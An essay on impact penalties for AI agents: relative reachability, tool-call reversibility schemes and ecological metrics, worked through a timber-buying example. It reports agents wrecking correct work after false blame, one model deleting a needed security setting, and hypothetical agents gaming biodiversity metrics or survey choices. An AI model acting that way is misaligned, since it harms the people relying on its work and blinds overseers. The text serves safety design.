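Relative reachability averages over every state, so an agent that calculates it exactly needs to know how reachable each state is from every other. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that this computation grows with the square of the number of states. If each of the 100 parcels of woodland is either standing or cleared, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) states and about $10^{60}$ pairs of states. Including the trees' ages or any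 animals in the description would add more.

Estimating the average from a random sample would miss the states that matter most, because about 99.8% of the possible woods have between 35 and 65 parcels standing. A sample of a thousand would very probably include neither the intact wood nor any wood too small for the bird.

Inaction rollouts also require a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect one because they built the gridworlds, but a purchasing agent's simulator would have to predict which trees a supplier would cut down if the agent placed no order.

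A coarser description greatly reduces the computation needed. If the agent tracks only the number of parcels standing, there are 101 states and about 10,000 pairs of states, which any laptop can handle. Computation is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for a designer who wants the penalty to work without choosing what to track.

### Learned substitutes

Researchers first tried to avoid the exact calculation by having agents learn from experience. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to give each state $s$ a number $h(s)$ that tends to rise as time passes. Vases break but don't mend themselves, so states with more broken vases get higher numbers. The agent's reward becomes

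$$r_t - \beta \max\big(h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\, 0\big).$$

This needs no simulator of inaction, and breaking a hundred vases costs about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

However, $h$ depends on whose actions produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In a repairer's workshop, intact pots come after broken ones, so the network would learn the wrong direction. Rahaman and colleagues used random actions to avoid this, but an agent acting at random may never see much of a complex environment.

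Ecological records could mislead the network in the same way. In data from abandoned farmland, old woodland comes last and so gets the highest $h$. An agent trained on those data would receive a penalty for letting a wood regrow but not for clearing one, because clearing lowers $h$. The formula also has no inaction baseline, so it would penalize the agent when a pond silts up by itself.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game with billions of states in which cells live and die by fixed rules, and an agent can destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its reward. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used SafeLife to test a version of the attainable utility penalty with a single learned auxiliary goal instead of many.

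The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress images of the game into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary goal. Compared with an ordinary agent, the penalized agent cut side effects by about 72% on the easiest building task, but by only a quarter on a task that involved removing cells. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it cut side effects by 61% and earned 11% more reward. On a fourth task, it earned less reward than the ordinary agent.

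Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal worked, and using four or eight made the results worse. Turner and colleagues again suspect the reason is that most goals become easier or harder together. This is less likely to help a rare beetle, because if the network learned its number from aerial photographs, the beetle's extinction would hardly change that number.

Later work applied the idea to language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, other models score each action an agent proposes, and the penalty is the difference between those scores and a safe default's. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on agents that do favours for one another, where some favours harm an absent team. Harm among the risky favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

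The same experiments suggest that agents choose safer ways to help when an automatic check reports the errors they have caused. Software can provide such a report within minutes, but ecological harm can take decades to appear, as when a bird species dies out 60 years after the clearing that caused its loss.

### Can the agent undo a tool call?

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are software functions such as "send an email" or "place an order". These agents have no list of possible states to average over. Several papers from 2026 instead sort tool calls by whether anyone can undo them.

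Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- *Idempotent* calls, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- *Reversible* calls have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file that it can delete.
- *Compensable* calls have no exact inverse, but the agent can make up for them acceptably, for instance by cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* calls include settled payments and the deletion of data that nobody has backed up.

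The scheme was tested on users who change their minds halfway through a task. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for everything from that point, and keeps the earlier work. With simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5). The agent threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

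*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1. A person first writes down how the agent could reverse each tool's effects. Before each tool call, the system searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it, gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. It tended to lower the scores of stronger agents, and the best model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so these results don't show whether the blocked calls were dangerous.

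Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, label 536 tools on 20 servers, from R0 for calls that only read information to R4 for effects that nobody can take back. A call that the system doesn't recognize gets R4. To count as exactly restorable, a change has to meet three conditions:

- somebody has a complete record of the previous state;
- the agent can restore that state without another person's help;
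- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The labels are still drafts. One author, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 of the tools and matched the existing label on only 75. Tests on files also showed that restoring a saved copy can erase work someone else has added since.

### Evidence before irreversible calls

Such classes are useful because software can use them to decide when to stop and ask. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. In its tests, an agent has correct, finished work and receives a message that falsely blames that work for a later fault. The agent can't access the facts that would settle the question, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The table combines results for two models, each running in four different agent programs.

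| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule: no undoing of verified work without new, checkable evidence | 13.2% |
| A block on irreversible calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same block, active only after warning signs in the conversation | 10.8% |

This is good evidence for requiring confirmation before an agent clears land. The written rule alone prevented most of the damage, but a rule relies on the agent to follow it. One of the two models deleted a security setting even though it had identified a website that needed it. A software block doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it works only if the software can detect which calls are irreversible.

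### Cancelling the order does not replant the wood

Suppose an agent buying timber for a furniture maker orders 500 cubic metres of oak, and the supplier allows cancellation within 30 days for a 5% fee. Under Zhai and colleagues' scheme, the order is compensable, like a ticket. If whoever writes POLAR's rules treats the fee as the only loss, the order scores 0.95 and goes through.

The supplier's crew fells a parcel of old woodland on the third day. On the tenth day the agent cancels the order, the company pays the fee, and the purchasing system shows no outstanding order. The woodland would still take 80 years to return, so the unreachability penalty is 0.55, as for any cleared parcel. A contract to clear land has the same problem, since cancelling it doesn't restore land that has already been cleared.

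Small losses also escape the penalty, as they did in the woodland. POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, so 71 such orders together score 0.95, the same as one order.

Waghmare and Sufi's conditions are closer to what is needed for ecology. Their specification covers the consequences of a call as well as the digital record, and the third condition fails once a crew has acted on an order. There is also no complete record of a wood from which to restore it. But their labels and experiments cover only software, such as files, databases and browser drafts. To apply the third condition to timber, the agent would have to know when the crew starts work.

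Errors in placing orders make this worse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li's finding that leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. A company can easily cancel a duplicate timber order, but by then the supplier may have felled the extra trees.

Splitting the order into two calls would help. The agent could reserve the timber with one and release it for felling with the other, and only the release would need a person's confirmation. Cancelling before the release would leave the wood as it was.

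### How agents' actions reach ecosystems

Purchasing is one of several ways AI can affect ecosystems. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with six experts. It covers AI in general, including systems that only advise people, so it documents more uses than autonomous agents have today.

| Route | Documented uses | Projected harms |
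|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and supply chains | Logistics and manufacturing | Cheaper but more polluting transport |
| Planning and public services | Water distribution, traffic and waste disposal | Local failures that spread to connected services |
| Farming | Image recognition on farm machinery | More monoculture, overproduction, and bad advice to small farms |
| Fisheries and forests | Management and wildlife monitoring | Errors that spread through ecosystems and food supplies |
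| Oil and gas | Exploration, transport, refining and leak detection | Extraction at sites that were previously unprofitable |

The table's middle column shows that AI is present on these routes, not that it has damaged an ecosystem. Schön and colleagues write that large-scale disruption of ecosystems "remains unquantified". Some of the local harms they describe, such as water shortages near data centres, come from AI's own hardware. A penalty on an agent's decisions about land or purchases would not reduce those harms.

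### What an agent would need

An agent needs an ecological model to predict these harms, and a model from one place may fail in another. A waste-sorting expert told Schön and colleagues that a model trained at one plant didn't work at another nearby. Woods probably differ from each other at least as much as waste plants do, so an agent would need local data to check its model.

An agent would also need data on where its actions take effect and what lives there. According to a biodiversity data expert in the same assessment, private firms in Germany survey wildlife for environmental impact assessments but usually give the results only to the client. Volunteers record birds mostly along roads and paths, which leaves large areas without records. An agent trained on their sightings might infer that birds prefer roads and treat the unvisited middle of a wood as empty.

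An agent would also lack the records it needs most, because experts would hide the exact locations of the rarest species from poachers. A conservation body could keep the locations secret and tell agents only whether a parcel is too sensitive to clear. It would have to limit the number of queries, since anyone who asked about every parcel could map the sensitive ones.

Attribution may be the hardest requirement. Schön and colleagues describe an "attribution problem" in AI's environmental effects: researchers may be able to measure the total harm without being able to assign it to one model, company or use. A timber order has a similar problem. Suppose the oak comes from a mill that buys from ten woods, and the old woodland supplies 5% of its timber. There are at least three ways to work out how much old woodland the order of 500 cubic metres consumes:

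- The order's average share is 25 cubic metres.
- If the other nine woods are already producing all they can, the mill may take the entire extra 500 from the old woodland.
- If the mill has already cut the timber and would otherwise sell it to somebody else, the order consumes none.

An impact penalty compares the world with and without the order, so it should use the difference the order makes, not the average share. That difference depends on the mill's spare capacity and its other customers, which a buyer rarely knows. With many buyers, even the correct figure can result in no penalty for anyone, as it did for the two agents with 11 clearings each.

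A designer could borrow Waghmare and Sufi's rule for unrecognized calls and assume the worst about timber of unknown origin. Suppose each order earns 3 units of reward and $\beta$ is 10. Timber that might come from old woodland gets a penalty of 5.5, so the agent refuses it. Timber from a plantation that regrows in 30 years gets 2.6, so the agent buys it if the supplier can prove where it came from. Suppliers would then have a reason to disclose their sources, and some would have a reason to forge the proof. Small growers who couldn't afford the paperwork would lose sales even if their woods were in excellent condition.

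## Which ecological variables should the penalty track?

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, which is why it gave the last pollinator in the meadow less protection than the first. A designer who wants to do better has to choose what to measure. The examples so far suggest five requirements for a good variable:

- It responds to a single small action, such as clearing one parcel of woodland.
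- It moves before the loss is final.
- Somebody can measure it where the agent acts, about as often as the agent acts.
- It lets people separate the agent's effect from the effects of weather and neighbours.
- An agent can't easily improve the number without improving the ecosystem.

*LIFE* (Eyres, Ball and colleagues, 2025) gives a different list of requirements, written for conservation planners. A metric should represent many kinds of species, mean the same thing everywhere, be divisible into parts and work for areas of different sizes. The list doesn't require the metric to stay reliable when somebody optimises it. That is reasonable for a map that planners consult, but a metric used in an agent's reward needs to meet that requirement.

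The ratings below are judgements.

| Variable | Small actions | Early | Measurable on site | Attributable | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat extent | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Habitat condition | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Connectivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Population abundance | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Chance that a species persists | Yes | Yes | No (modelled) | Yes | Partly |
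| Risk of ecosystem collapse | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Distance to a known threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Welfare of individual animals | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The Essential Biodiversity Variables, a framework from the monitoring network GEO BON, list the kinds of measurement that underlie most biodiversity indices, from genetic diversity to ecosystem structure. They work best as a checklist for finding what an index omits. For instance, genetic diversity is on the list, but none of the indices discussed here include it.

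### Habitat

Habitat extent is the easiest variable to measure. The usual index for a species is its Area of Habitat, the part of its range with the right vegetation and elevation. Eyres and colleagues mapped it for 30,875 land vertebrates, starting from 100-metre pixels. The index counts all suitable habitat equally and doesn't show whether any animals live there.

Habitat extent also misses harm that leaves the habitat standing. Ward, Carwardine and colleagues (2021), in *A national‐scale dataset for threats impacting Australia’s imperiled flora and fauna*, asked experts about 1,795 threatened species and other groups. Habitat loss, fragmentation and degradation affected 1,210 of them, more than any other threat. Among threats with a high or medium impact, however, invasive species and disease were the most common. If an agent's machinery carries a plant disease into a wood, the extent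 of the wood stays the same for years.

Connectivity distinguishes a parcel at the edge of a wood from one that joins the wood's two halves. The Species Habitat Index combines changes in the size and connectivity of each species' habitat. *Choosing fit-for-purpose biodiversity impact indicators for agriculture in the Brazilian Cerrado ecoregion* (Rabeschini, Persson and colleagues, 2025) calculated it on a 5-kilometre grid for the Cerrado, a savanna of about 2 million km². Species there had lost 35% of their habitat on this measure. The standard index doesn't assign losses to particular land uses, but an agent that knows which parcel it is about to clear can calculate how the clearing would change the index. The agent would need its own map, because the 5-kilometre grid is far too coarse for this.

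Condition matters because a degraded wood can keep its full extent. England's official score for condition is also the one with the best-documented problems.

### A metric under pressure

Since February 2024, most new developments in England have had to raise a site's "biodiversity units" by at least 10% and maintain the gain for 30 years. Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues (2025), in *England’s statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, give the formula for each parcel of habitat:

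$$\text{units} = A \times D \times C \times S.$$

$A$ is the area in hectares and $D$ is the distinctiveness of the habitat type, from 1 to 8. $C$ is its condition, which an ecologist scores as poor (1), moderate (2) or good (3). $S$ gives extra credit for supporting a local nature strategy. Future habitat also loses some units for delay and the risk of failure.

Because the formula multiplies area by quality, a developer can offset lost land by promising to improve what remains. For example, ten hectares of "modified" grassland in poor condition, with a distinctiveness ($D$) of 2, are worth 20 units. Suppose a developer builds on six hectares and promises to turn the other four into a richer grassland ($D = 4$) in moderate condition. Those four hectares are worth 32 units before the deductions, so the project meets the 10% target if the deductions are less than about 31%.

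Something close to this happened in four English councils that adopted biodiversity net gain policies early, according to a University of Kent study described in ENN's *Mandatory biodiversity net gain may not deliver the desired outcomes for nature*. Developers promised a net gain in biodiversity while considerable areas of habitat disappeared, mostly low-value grassland and cropland. They offset the loss by committing to better habitat years later. In a survey reported in AiDash's *Ecologists warn of ‘perverse outcomes’ of BNG metric* (2024), half of the respondents had professional ethical concerns, for example about perverse outcomes or pressure to deliver the 10% gain.

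This doesn't prove that any developer meant to cheat, and the policy is partly intended to trade poor grassland for better grassland. But an agent that maximises units would find the same exchange without intending to deceive, and it would gain most where nobody checks the promised habitat.

Honest mistakes also produce false gains. When a habitat stays in poor condition, an ecologist can only err upwards. Suppose each of two surveys has a 30% chance of rating a poor habitat as moderate. A change from poor to moderate counts as a gain of 100%, while the reverse counts as a loss of only 50%, so the average recorded change is a gain of 10.5% even though the habitat hasn't changed. Salamanca Leon and colleagues found in simulations that such errors could be enough to produce the required 10% gain. In their online test, which used photographs and videos, 155 ecologists recognised poor habitat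 more reliably than good, though error rates in the field may differ. An agent that could choose the surveyor or the survey date could exploit these errors to record gains repeatedly without improving the habitat.

According to Goodhart's law, an indicator loses the information that made it useful once it becomes a target. *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (Newton, 2011) applied this principle to an index of extinction risk. England's metric already contained little information about animals. Salamanca Leon and colleagues cite research in which it tracked most measures of plant diversity but was not closely related to common measures for birds, butterflies or other invertebrates.

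### Counting animals and plants

Counting the organisms themselves avoids some of these problems but creates others. The best-known abundance index, the Living Planet Index, averages changes in vertebrate populations. It takes the logarithm of each population's year-to-year change, averages these within groups of species and regions, and multiplies the results together over time (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024, *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*). The 2022 edition reported an average decline of 69% since 1970.

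Toszogyova and colleagues argue that the method exaggerates the decline. In their example, a population stays at three animals. One pair of surveys records three and then five, and another records three and then one. Both errors are two animals, but the first multiplies the count by 1.67 while the second divides it by 3, so the index falls by a quarter. Sparse early records also have too much influence. When the researchers removed four counts of one viper population from the 1970s, the index for Europe and northern Asia changed from a 17% decline to a 72% increase.

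For a land-management agent, the main problem with population counts is noise. If a bird's numbers vary by 20% from year to year, no count will show the effect of clearing one parcel in a hundred. Counts are better for checking an agent's forecasts every few years than for setting the penalty for each action.

The Biodiversity Intactness Index measures abundance relative to a reference, usually the landscape before modern industrial society. *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* (Clements, Biggs and colleagues, 2025) used estimates from 200 experts and found that populations in the region averaged 76% (± 14 percentage points) of their reference size. An agent could look up the averages for unprotected, unconverted land (79%) and cropland (48%) and use the difference as a penalty for ploughing. This penalty would be the same for each parcel, no matter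 how many had already been ploughed.

The index also gives every species equal weight. Some groups of large mammals have fallen to about a fifth of their former numbers, but there are so few of these species that they hardly affect the average. The index's value also depends on the baseline. *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index* reports much lower values for tropical forests than an earlier estimate of 92%, partly because it used a stricter baseline.

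### The chance that a species survives

A good measure of extinction risk would rise with each clearing, long before the last animal died. Two global metrics try to provide one.

LIFE, the metric that Eyres and colleagues developed, estimates a species' chance of avoiding extinction caused by habitat loss over the next hundred years as

$$P = \left(\frac{\text{habitat now}}{\text{habitat without people}}\right)^{0.25}$$

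with a maximum of 1. Because the curve steepens as habitat disappears, the same clearing does more harm to a species that has already lost most of its range. LIFE adds up the changes for all the species in a place, which gives the expected number of extinctions. It therefore bases the penalty rate on everybody's past clearing, as the woodland example required. It also suits species that die out late, because the full increase in risk counts in the year of the clearing. For restoration this is a fault, since the credit would arrive decades before the trees did.

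The exponent of 0.25 is an assumption taken from earlier studies, and Eyres and colleagues say that nobody knows the true curve. If 71% of the habitat is lost, the loss of persistence is 0.27 with an exponent of 0.25, 0.12 with an exponent of 0.1, and 0.71 with an exponent of 1. LIFE also leaves out fragmentation, hunting, invasive species, plants and invertebrates. Its published maps have cells of about 3.4 km² and are suited to changes of between 0.5 and 1,000 km². If each parcel in the woodland example is one hectare, clearing one affects only a fiftieth of the minimum area, so a designer could use LIFE's curve but not its published maps.

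STAR, the Species Threat Abatement and Restoration metric, measures how much people could reduce extinction risk by ending threats in a place. According to Mair, Bennun and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptual framework for the implementation of the Species Threat Abatement and Restoration*, the score for one species and one threat multiplies three numbers:

- the percentage of the species' remaining habitat that lies in the area;
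- a weight for its Red List category, from 1 for near threatened to 4 for critically endangered;
- the share of its expected decline that the threat causes.

If the woodland bird lives nowhere else, one parcel contains 1% of its habitat when all 100 parcels stand and 3.3% when 30 are left, so the score per parcel rises as the wood shrinks. But STAR gives no weight to a species of "least concern", so an agent could clear much of a common bird's habitat before the score rose above zero.

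STAR's global scores are calculated as if each species were spread evenly over its habitat and threats were equally severe everywhere. Mair and colleagues describe how to correct the scores with local evidence. Their method drops a species if nobody can document it in the area, even though it may be present but unrecorded. An agent that ran its own surveys would therefore gain by searching badly, so someone else should run them.

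### How close an ecosystem is to collapse

The IUCN Red List of Ecosystems rates the risk of collapse under five criteria, lettered A to E. The table simplifies the main thresholds in IUCN's summary sheet.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: area lost in 50 years | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| B: number of 10 × 10 km squares occupied, with signs of decline or threat | 50 or fewer | 20 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
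| C: severity of physical degradation, over at least 80% of the area in 50 years | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| D: severity of disruption to living processes, over the same area and period | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| E: estimated chance of collapse | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 50 years | 50% in 50 years |

*Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* explains that the overall rating is the worst result on any criterion, not an average. This makes the rating hard to game, because improving one aspect of an ecosystem can't hide severe damage to another. *Using the Red List of Ecosystems and the Nature-based Solutions Global Standard* (Vasseur and Andrade, 2024) reports that experts have rated more than 4,000 ecosystem types in 63 countries.

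The categories are too coarse to set the penalty for a single action. Suppose the 100 parcels were the only wood of their kind. Under Criterion A, the wood would be Endangered after 50 clearings and still Endangered after 71, when the bird is extinct. Under Criterion B, it would be Critically Endangered as soon as it showed signs of continuing decline, because it occupies so few squares, and its rating would then stay the same until it collapsed.

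Criteria C and D use a measure that is more useful for an agent, relative severity, which IUCN defines as the amount of degradation expressed as a percentage of the change that would cause collapse. If a lake began at 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus per litre and turns murky at 0.23, its relative severity at 0.14 is 50%. Each rise of 0.01 adds about 5.6 percentage points, so the measure registers every small step while the water is still clear. Few ecosystems have a threshold known this well, but where one is known, distance to it is probably the best variable to track.

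### One animal at a time

Every index discussed so far can stay constant while animals die and others replace them. Welfare scientists often use the Five Domains model, which grades an animal's nutrition, surroundings, health and behaviour, and infers its mental state from them. An assessor can apply it to a single deer but not to every mouse in a wood, so an agent would have to estimate how many animals an action affects and how badly. Such estimates would be crude and would mostly cover species that people already monitor, but leaving welfare out of the penalty would give it a weight of zero.

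### A penalty for the hundred parcels

The value-difference form takes a weighted sum of losses over a list of things worth keeping, so it can combine several of these variables. For the woodland, let $h$ be the number of old parcels standing, whoever cleared the rest, and let $c_i$ be the condition of parcel $i$, which is 0.9 for old woodland and 0 for a field. The bird lives nowhere else. The two variables are

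$$P = \left(\frac{h}{100}\right)^{0.25} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{i=1}^{100} c_i.$$

$P$ is the bird's chance of persisting on the LIFE curve, and $E$ is condition-weighted extent as a share of its original value. Both describe the wood as it stands, so future regrowth doesn't count. With the stepwise inaction baseline $s'$, the penalty for moving to state $s$ is

$$d = 0.8\,\max\big(P(s')-P(s),\,0\big) + 0.2\,\max\big(E(s')-E(s),\,0\big).$$

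The agent also has a hard floor of 50 standing parcels, which it may not go below unless people agree. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the floor are illustrative, although 50 parcels is also the point at which the wood would qualify as Endangered under criterion A.

The table shows the summed penalties before scaling, if the agent keeps cleared parcels under crops. It compares them with plain relative reachability in three versions.

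| | 10 clearings | 50 clearings | 71 clearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of persistence | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Loss of condition-weighted extent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Combined penalty** | **0.04** | **0.23** | **0.35** |
| Hard floor | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Relative reachability, regrowth certain, no discount | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Relative reachability, no regrowth, parcels counted | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
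| Relative reachability, no regrowth, each parcel separate | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.41 figure comes from a description that records the number of parcels and whether the bird is alive. The bird can be alive with any number of parcels from 30 to 100, which makes 71 states, and there are another 101 states in which it is extinct. Its extinction puts 71 of the 172 states out of reach. This version penalizes the extinction heavily but does not penalize anything that leads up to it.

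The combined penalty adds more for each clearing than for the one before. At $\beta = 500$, it adds 2.0 for the first and 3.5 for the seventy-first, so an agent that earns 3 units per parcel has no reason to clear the whole wood once it has started. Relative reachability added less for each successive clearing when each parcel was listed separately.

The floor is still essential. The LIFE curve doesn't include the bird's threshold, so it gives the bird a 73% chance of surviving on 29 parcels, where in this example it has none. After subtracting the penalty, the agent would earn 36.4 units by clearing 50 parcels and 35.5 by clearing 71, so the weighted sum hardly distinguishes between a wood with the bird and one without it. Without the floor, the agent would stop with 40 parcels standing, or with 12 if the price of wheat doubled.

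Taking the "max" separately for each variable prevents the offsetting that England's metric permits. Later planting earns no credit to offset a clearing, and better condition can't make up for a lower chance of persistence. As with the reference-site penalty, any incentive to restore has to come from the task reward.

The combined penalty also captures the deer damage from the accounting example. If the agent lets the deer in and they lower every parcel's condition from 0.9 to 0.8, the penalty is about 11 units. But if the agent digs up the last plants of the rare orchid, the penalty is almost zero, because the orchid is not on the list.

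### Who sets the weights?

Small changes to the weights have large effects. Without the floor, and with $\beta$ still at 500, the agent leaves 31 parcels if all the weight is on persistence and 40 with the weights above. If all the weight is on extent, the penalty for each clearing is 5 units, so the agent clears nothing.

Published indices are just as sensitive to weighting. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, used the same data to calculate the decline in vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2012 with and without weights. They found a 20% decline without weights and a 58% decline when they weighted each group and region by its number of species.

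Interested parties may therefore try to choose the measure that favors them, as Rabeschini and colleagues warn. In their study of the Cerrado, a model that relates the number of species to the area of habitat attributed 7 of 14 potential global extinctions to pasture and 3 to soy. STAR, applied to the same species and maps, gave crops a score of 8,785 and livestock 5,095. A soy trader would prefer the first measure and a beef company the second, and each could defend its choice on scientific grounds.

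The agent's operator should therefore not set the weights alone. Canada's process for choosing valued components is a better model because local people can propose components. Ecologists could then estimate the curves and thresholds, which are factual matters even where the evidence is poor. Whoever has the authority to decide should publish the weights before the agent calculates any penalties, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favoured project. The agent could also test each large plan under several sets of weights and refer it to people when they give conflicting results.

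### Can a penalty be neutral?

Some designers would rather avoid these disputes by using no list. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that didn't define disruption by features chosen in advance, because such definitions need a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to complex and varied environments. Relative reachability, for example, would penalize the loss of the orchid even if nobody had ranked it, provided that the state description included it. A general measure also leaves fewer numbers for lobbyists to dispute.

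But weighting all states equally is also a choice, and few people would openly defend rating a lifeless meadow as highly as a flowering one. Describing the states involves further choices, such as whether to include orchids. Ecological indices also weight species differently, and no ecological measurement could show which weighting is right. LIFE counts all species equally whatever their Red List status (*Food impacts on species extinction risks* states this directly), whereas STAR gives a critically endangered species four times the weight of a near-threatened one.

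The argument that every choice of variables is a moral choice therefore seems stronger. The neutral measure, relative reachability, could still be useful if a designer added it to the list with a small weight, as a precaution against whatever the other terms omit.

The hardest choice is whether to track species or individual animals. On Palmyra, conservation workers poisoned about 40,000 rats to help native trees and seabirds. Suppose, for illustration, that this raised one tree species' chance of surviving the century by 0.4. If that were the only benefit, approving the eradication would mean valuing the species' certain survival at least as much as the lives of 100,000 rats. Someone who cares only about species would give the rats no weight, while someone who puts most weight on individual suffering could reject the exchange or accept it only with a quicker poison.

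The two sides would also disagree about returning a predator to a wood, which might help rare plants recover from grazing but would mean frightening deaths for many deer. If the penalty included both a persistence term and a welfare term, the agent would settle every such case by the ratio of their weights. Where a plan would kill thousands of animals to save a species, it would be better for the agent to report the two figures separately and let people decide.
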